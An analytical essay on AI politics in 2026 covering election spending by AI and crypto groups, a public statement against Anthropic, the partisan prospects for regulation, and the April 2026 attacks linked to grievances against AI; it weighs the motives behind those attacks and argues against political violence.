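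On the morning after the election, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted twelve competitive races with a known winner in which cryptocurrency and AI groups had spent money. Their side had lost nine, and they had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. Much of that was probably cryptocurrency money, given how little Leading the Future had spent by late October, so the figures are weak evidence about AI. A later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), pointed out that the two industries could still claim many victories because they had backed candidates in safe seats.

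*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom the super PACs supported lost, including the South Carolina candidate. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

The election results don't establish that voters punished candidates for accepting AI money. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans lost regardless of who had paid for their advertisements. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping to shape important races, but exit polls and the records of individual candidates don't show clearly that AI changed who won. The results do suggest that AI money couldn't rescue candidates in a bad year for their party.

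Candidates who feared the industry's money may be less afraid of it now. That would help every coalition for regulation, whether its members care about household bills, billionaires or extinction.

### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic's support for Public First is awkward for safety campaigners because the company is also building some of the most powerful AI systems. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to the statement, Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause even if competitors didn't.

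The Center for AI Safety said that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

We can't infer much about who would support regulation from the statement's broad list of signatories, because people can agree that a company is hypocritical without agreeing on a law. Either grievance could be a reason to sign. Walt could sign because Anthropic is racing towards something it considers dangerous, and Denise because she thinks a company valued at $1.5 trillion shouldn't get credit for good intentions. But the accelerationists presumably don't want a moratorium.

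The statement is better evidence that safety campaigners will attack a company that shares many of their fears. That could help them persuade people like Denise, who suspects that warnings about extinction are advertising for AI companies. The Center for AI Safety would be harder to accuse of marketing Anthropic's products because it attacked the company in the month Anthropic listed its shares.

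It could also lose the coalition some of its allies. Anthropic gives money to the side that wants regulation, and employees such as Evan Hubinger have given some of the most persuasive warnings. If the company and its staff come to see campaigners as enemies, they may become less willing to help. Other companies might also conclude that safety promises only give critics something to hold against them. Campaigners can reduce that risk by demanding the same rules for every developer, as the RAISE Act does for those above its revenue threshold, instead of asking the public to decide which company is good.

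### The risk of becoming a party issue

Regulation could stall if voters come to see it as a Democratic cause. Fear of extinction has already grown among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. Democratic governors who may run for president in 2028 have also begun competing on the issue. In September, Wes Moore of Maryland published a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight.

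The Democrats' victory makes this more likely, since they will decide which bills reach a vote in the new Congress. They will still need Republicans, because Trump can veto a bill and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers.

People in both parties resent AI elites. Sanders and Bannon both attack technology billionaires, and they attended the same AI conference in September, but they would find it harder to agree on what to do. A Republican who distrusts Silicon Valley may also distrust a new federal department and is unlikely to want the government to own half of an AI company. In the Engagious tests, conservatives accepted specific safety rules more readily than "more regulation" in general.

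The public-share plan therefore seems the most likely of the main demands to divide the parties. Local limits on data centres seem the least likely, because most Republicans also oppose having one nearby. A ban on superintelligence falls between the two, because most Republican voters support it but its sponsors are progressives and the Republican president is hostile to it. The safest way to keep the ban from becoming a party issue would be to find prominent Republican sponsors early, even if that means a narrower bill. Ted Cruz's work with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on catastrophic risks shows that such partners exist, but also that they may be willing to ask for much less.

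### Coalitions outside the United States

British campaigners would have to choose different demands, because most of the AI owners people resent are American. Parliament could tax AI companies' sales in Britain or restrict data centres there, but it couldn't give the public half of OpenAI. A British worker in Denise's position would have a better chance of protecting her job than of getting a share of the profits.

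She would have plenty of potential allies. *Artificial Debates* discusses a survey of nearly 3,000 adults in which 85% of people in the UK wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% had confidence in voluntary guidelines. The survey's two most hostile groups, the "Alarmed Populists" and the "Disengaged Traditionalists", made up 45% of the population. Only 31% of the Disengaged Traditionalists had ever used AI, so a campaign about chatbots at work might mean little to them.

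These people may not end up in one party. Voters who leave Labour and worry about AI have been moving to both Reform UK and the Greens, so a campaign might do better to seek support across parties, as ControlAI has done. But Britain can't stop American or Chinese companies from building superintelligence, so a British Walt would need his government to push for a treaty.

An international coalition would depend more on governments that can check whether others are keeping their promises than on crowds. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called in September for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards. Security officials would have to decide what inspectors could see, so they would matter more than environmentalists or unions.

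Resentment could work against a treaty. A government whose voters are angry about depending on American billionaires might fund its own AI company, adding another competitor to the race that frightens Walt.

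## How each grievance bears on political violence

Almost everyone who opposes AI companies does so peacefully. But in one week of April 2026, somebody shot at a councillor's home in Indianapolis, somebody threw a fire-bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and somebody fired a gun near Altman's home two days later. The evidence that police and prosecutors have disclosed doesn't clearly support either of the explanations commentators quickly offered, warnings about extinction and anger at billionaires.

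### Three incidents in April 2026

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April, somebody fired 13 rounds at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", as WFYI (2026) reported. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home but unhurt. Less than a week earlier, he had supported a data centre in his district despite residents' protests. Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident", according to CBS News, and the FBI joined the investigation. Investigators had arrested nobody by mid-April.

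The fire-bombing came four days later. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the allegations against Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors say he travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company, threw a fire-bomb at the man's home, then went to the company's headquarters and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. The fire damaged a gate, and nobody was hurt. Police say he was carrying a document called "Your Last Warning", which argued for killing AI executives and their investors and listed names and addresses.

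Moreno-Gama faces federal charges and eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. He is presumed innocent, and on 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which carry sentences of 19 years to life, Newsday (2026) reported. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. A judge then set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

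He may not have acted alone. In June, San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman who had called his hotel to request a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, though.

The gunshot near Altman's home on 12 April may not have been an attack. Jasmine Sun described it the next day as two people shooting at his door. A few days later, Nolan wrote that it was unclear whether the shot had anything to do with Altman. Police had arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. They released both while continuing to investigate, and neither had any reported connection to Moreno-Gama, according to Transformer.

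### What the suspects' words suggest

| Incident | Signs of extinction fear | Signs of elite resentment | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shots at Gibson's home | None known | None stated, though the shooter may have resented the developer or the lack of consent | Worry about bills, water or noise |
| Fire-bomb at Altman's home | The accused wrote that the race to build AI would probably end in human extinction | He called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" and "almost nothing like you" | His lawyer says he was psychotic |
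| Gunshot near Altman's home | None known | None known | Careless use of a gun |

Moreno-Gama's writings come closest to the merged complaint. In a post quoted by jasmi.news, he accused AI executives of "gambling with your future and the lives of your children". Jacob Coxon made nearly the same accusation five months later, without calling for anyone to be hurt. Walt, the retired pharmacist, might have written the words about children's lives. Denise, the bookkeeper, might have agreed that the executives were nothing like her.

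*Beyond Misuse*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, treats Moreno-Gama as motivated mainly by existential risk, if the allegations are true. It also suggests that such people may choose targets whose loss would delay AI, such as infrastructure or key staff. Killing one chief executive would probably not do that, since OpenAI's board could appoint another. Targeting a famous man at his home looks more like an attempt to punish him or send a message. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, quotes Moreno-Gama as writing that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to tell others to kill. He had also suggested "Luigi'ing" technology bosses, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

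If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, his writings may explain his choice of target but not why he became violent. A person in the same condition ten years earlier might have fixated on a different danger and a different company.

The Indianapolis note is even harder to interpret. It objected to data centres, and most opponents of data centres seem to worry mainly about household bills. Police have not found the shooter, who may have shared that worry, resented a distant developer, or hated AI.

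### How fear of extinction could justify an attack

To conclude that fear of extinction justifies violence, a person has to accept four claims:

1. AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. Peaceful methods will fail or take too long.
3. An attack would make extinction less likely.
4. It is right to kill a few people in order to save many.

Campaigners such as PauseAI argue for something like the first claim but reject the second, since they work through petitions and lobbying. *Beyond Misuse* makes a similar distinction, saying that a would-be attacker can find both the danger and governments' failure to deal with it described in respectable research and the companies' own statements. The attacker only has to add the belief that no institution will act, so individuals must.

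The third claim has the weakest reasoning, because nobody can measure an attack's tiny effect on the chance of extinction, or even tell whether it would be good or bad. Suppose somebody thinks an attack would lower that chance by a thousandth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average, which can make a murder seem justified. But if the attack discredited the campaign for a pause and raised the chance of extinction by the same amount, 80,000 more people would die on average. The would-be attacker is therefore weighing a certain killing against a made-up estimate of the lives it would save.

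People who reject the fourth claim don't need this arithmetic. Most moral traditions forbid killing someone who poses no immediate threat, even for a good cause, and most people who fear extinction presumably agree.

The people with the strongest beliefs about extinction and the best access to AI systems haven't turned to violence. *Beyond Misuse* considers whether a disillusioned AI researcher might sabotage a company, but it found no documented case of one committing or planning political violence. Researchers who lost faith in their employers have resigned, published warnings and endorsed bills. This is fairly good evidence that belief in extinction doesn't lead directly to violence, though these researchers also have better ways than most people to make themselves heard.

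### How resentment supplies a target

Resentment of elites can lead to violence more directly because it already comes with someone to blame. An attacker motivated by resentment can act out of a desire for revenge alone, without believing that the attack would save anyone.

*Beyond Misuse* argues that AI makes this more likely because it obscures who decided what. If Denise lost her job to the invoicing software, her employer could say it had only bought a product, the vendor could say it had only sold a tool, and the company whose model ran the tool would never have heard of her. *Beyond Misuse* calls this the "accountability gap" and suggests that people who can't find anyone responsible for a harm may turn on whoever is most visible, and Altman is very visible. Sun thinks that people who saw the UnitedHealthcare chief as a justified target will increasingly see AI executives the same way.

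But because executives can hire guards, this kind of anger may most endanger people who can't, such as researchers on open campuses or local officials who approve data centres. Those officials often have public home addresses and little or no security. If resentment of AI companies' owners did lead to the shooting at Gibson's home, it endangered a councillor and a child who had none of the owners' wealth or power.

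A case from the same month shows that anger at employers can lead to destruction without any mention of AI. Federal prosecutors allege that Chamel Abdulkarim, a warehouse worker in Ontario, California, set fire to a distribution centre while filming himself complaining about his pay, and that he compared his actions to the UnitedHealthcare killing. The fire caused an estimated $500 million in damage. *Beyond Misuse* treats the case as a model for future attacks by workers who have lost their jobs to AI, but that is speculation, because Abdulkarim's stated complaint was low wages.

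#### The audience after two attacks

Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, was shot dead in New York in December 2024. About a week later, an Emerson College poll found that 41% of voters under 30 considered the killing completely or somewhat acceptable. Supporters of Luigi Mangione, who was charged with the killing, raised money for his defence, sold merchandise with his face on it and drew him as a saint. The political scientist Robert Pape said the case showed that norms of violence were "spreading into the commercial sector".

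The fire-bombing of Altman's home got a similar reception on social media. Transformer quotes one Instagram user asking where to contribute to the bail fund and a Reddit user admiring anyone who could "pour a good cocktail in this weather". Many of the Instagram users posted under their full names. The New Republic also found people revelling in the attacks on Altman and Gibson.

The applause came mostly from people outside the AI safety world. Researchers and campaigners who worry about extinction, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the fire-bombing. The accused had written about extinction, but the people cheering him seemed to care more that his alleged target was a rich technology boss. Would-be attackers who want admiration are therefore more likely to get it from people who resent elites than from people who share their fear of extinction.

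Online comments are a poor measure of how many people feel this way. People who find an attack funny are more likely to comment than those who find it upsetting, and someone who jokes about an attack doesn't necessarily support murder. None of the polls described earlier asked about the attack on Altman.

### Surveys exaggerate support for violence

Polls tend to overstate support for political violence, so the Emerson figure may be too high. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and colleagues tested this in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), using four survey experiments with 4,904 people. The two main problems they found were that some questions were vague enough to cover anything from shoving to murder, and that some people weren't paying attention and answered at random. The earlier estimates they examined had a median of 18.5%. After they dealt with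 both problems, their own estimates had a median of 2.9%. Nearly everyone also wanted prosecutors to charge people who committed political violence.

Random answers matter so much because true support is low. Suppose 3% of people really approve of an attack, and a pollster offers five answers, two of which express approval. If one person in ten answers at random, those people will add four points of false approval. The poll will then show almost 7% approval, more than double the true figure.

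The question about Thompson was less vague, since it concerned a particular, widely known killing, but inattention could still have affected the answers. A national poll of 1,000 people also often includes only 100 to 200 young voters, which gives a margin of error of roughly eight points for that group. Among voters of all ages, Emerson found that 17% considered the killing acceptable and 68% unacceptable. The poll suggests that a substantial minority of young Americans were willing to excuse the killing, but it can't give a precise size for that minority. It also can't show how many would help an attacker, which is a far more extreme step than calling a stranger's act "somewhat acceptable".

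### The Unabomber and later attacks on technology

Americans have seen a campaign of violence against technology before. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995. His targets included computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives. He believed that industrial technology was destroying human freedom and that people had to bring down the whole industrial system.

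Kaczynski objected to technological society itself, rather than to the risk of extinction or the wealth of technology's owners. Neither taxing the owners nor proving the machines safe would have satisfied him. He had more in common with the Americans who told Blue Rose Research that they rejected a future run by AI even if it went well, although almost none of them would consider posting a bomb. He also cared little about his victims as individuals. His last bomb killed a timber lobbyist who opened a parcel addressed to the man's predecessor.

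Kaczynski's bombings didn't noticeably slow technology down, but they brought him readers. Two newspapers jointly paid to publish his manifesto in 1995 after he offered to stop killing. His brother recognised the ideas and the style, which led to Kaczynski's arrest the following year. He still has admirers. On 3 April 2026, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts inspired by him. Lubrano reports that the suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers.

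Most of the recent attacks in Europe have been on property, and anarchists have usually claimed responsibility. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to a construction site for an AI data centre in Meudon, France. It accused the data centre's owner of complicity in surveillance and war. In January a German network called the Vulkangruppe attacked power cables in Berlin, cutting off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. It said it was acting against the fossil fuel industry and AI's demand for power.

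These statements are closer to elite resentment than to fear of extinction, since the groups objected to governments and "techno-elites" using machines to control people. But they cared more about war, surveillance and the environment than about the fortunes of particular executives. The Vulkangruppe has been attacking infrastructure since 2011, long before ChatGPT, so AI may be a new target for an old campaign rather than the cause of a new one. Denise would have had good reason to hate the Berlin attack if it had left her without heating in January.

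### Why beliefs don't reveal who will attack

Neither grievance helps much in predicting who will become violent, because so many peaceful people hold both. In The Argument's June poll, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction. That is more than 40 million Americans, and prosecutors have accused one person of attacking an AI executive over a similar belief. Even more people distrust the leaders of AI companies. Police surveillance of everyone with either opinion would cover most of the country.

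In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko (2017) similarly separate extreme opinion from extreme action. Most people with extreme opinions never act on them, and some people join violent groups for friendship, status or excitement and pick up the opinions later.

People's behavior before an attack is more revealing. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks on their own. They had no common profile, but the attacks were rarely impulsive, and in most cases other people had known about the attacker's grievance, beliefs or intentions. Many had also had some contact with a wider movement or pressure group. Moreno-Gama reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public forum on Discord, a chat platform, where he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist"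 after a fictional war against thinking machines. Membership in such a forum is nearly useless for finding attackers, since most members are harmless. There is much more reason for concern when a member begins to talk about killing particular people.

#### Too few attacks to count

It is also too early to say whether violence over AI is increasing in the United States. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported no clear trend as of April. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described the attack on Altman's home as another step in a quiet, years-long escalation. These views are compatible because GNET was writing about anti-technology violence in general, not just violence over AI.

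If the gunshot near Altman's home was careless, two of the April incidents were attacks. Two attacks in a year could easily happen by chance whether the long-run average was one a year or four. Even that range assumes that attacks are independent, which they may not be if one attacker copies another.

Two attacks can't show which grievance is more dangerous. The police haven't named a suspect for one of them, and the man accused of the other expressed both grievances and may have been psychotic. If detectives found that the Indianapolis shooter had a private quarrel with Gibson and used the note to mislead them, only one attack would remain as evidence.

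Better records would make the wider pattern easier to see. Lubrano points out that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, because existing databases often file them under labels such as "anarchist" or "right-wing". But whoever compiled one would still have to decide which motive to record when an attacker gives several.

### Would violence help or hurt the cause?

People who want AI regulated have a moral reason to oppose violence and a practical reason to ask how the public reacts to it. Research on the radical flank effect is mixed.

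Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested the effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement. Some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

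Other experiments suggest that radical protest can reduce support for the whole movement. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) found that people became less supportive of movements whose members blocked roads or damaged property. People thought these protesters were behaving immorally and identified with them less. So a radical group might make one moderate organisation look better while reducing support for the cause.

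Neither set of experiments resembles an attempt to kill someone in the news. Participants also knew which group had done what, whereas many Americans have never heard of PauseAI. If they first hear of it because a man accused of attempted murder used its forum, they may not see it as the reasonable alternative. Anton Leicht's worry that extremists will damage moderates' reputation seems more realistic here than the hope that moderates will benefit from the contrast.

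The polls don't suggest that the April attacks changed opinion much either way. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely moved between March and September. The many other events in between, including the break-in at Hugging Face, could have hidden a small effect.

### Do the warnings incite violence?

After the attack on Altman's home, some people online blamed "AI doomers", people who warn that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and that violence was contrary to everything it stood for. In Indianapolis, the neighbourhood group opposing the data centre also condemned the shooting, saying in a statement, "We will not allow violence to define this movement" (Mirror Indy, 2026). Altman wrote that he empathised with people's anti-technology feelings but that everyone should "de-escalate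 the rhetoric and tactics" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

American law counts speech as incitement only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Saying that AI might cause extinction doesn't come close to meeting that test. Critics are mostly making a looser claim, that if people keep hearing that a few executives are about to kill their children, someone will eventually try to stop the executives. Sun accepts a version of this claim. She doesn't blame AI safety campaigners or critical journalists for the attacks, but she thinks violence is a predictable consequence of inflammatory language.

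Some campaigners have gone further than warning. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said people ought to go to AI companies' laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the companies down. The Center's decision suggests it distinguished between describing a danger and telling people, even hypothetically, to destroy buildings.

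Campaigners have a strong reply to the looser charge. If they stopped talking, people would still hear that AI might kill everyone, because Altman himself signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and similar warnings come from other AI executives and Senate testimony. But a frightened person would no longer hear anyone suggest writing to Congress.

Transformer argues that political organising gives people a better outlet for their anger. It cites the climate movement, which has told the public for decades that human survival is at stake without provoking the attacks on oil executives that one might expect. This is useful evidence that frightening messages don't reliably lead people to kill. But environmentalism has had a violent fringe. *Beyond Misuse* counts 239 significant arsons or bombings by the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental network, between 1995 and 2010. Climate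 change is also gradual, so it gives an attacker less reason to think that everything depends on acting this year.

The case of Moreno-Gama complicates both sides' arguments. His lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, and he had found PauseAI, a group that organises them. If the allegations are true, having a peaceful outlet didn't stop him. But he had posted 34 messages on a forum, which is very different from spending every week with other volunteers who would notice if he became ill. One case can't show whether PauseAI's existence makes such attacks more or less likely, because nobody knows how many other frightened people it has steered towards petitions.

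Campaigners could make their language safer without weakening their warnings. Walt can tell his neighbours that a new AI system might kill them, and that Congress should ban it, without calling the people who build it psychopaths. The insult adds no evidence about the risk and makes it easier to see those people as targets. Likewise, people who resent AI's owners can demand half of a company's shares without treating its chief executive as less than human.

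Governments can also make violence more likely by leaving peaceful opponents with no way to succeed. In 1977, French police killed one demonstrator and wounded more than 100 others at a protest against a nuclear reactor at Creys-Malville. Research cited in *Beyond Misuse* found that such repression pushed parts of the anti-nuclear movement towards sabotage. The article and Lubrano both warn against treating critics of AI as extremists. A government that put PauseAI or a neighbourhood group in Indianapolis on a terrorism watch list would give their angriest members a reason to believe that peaceful methods cannot work.
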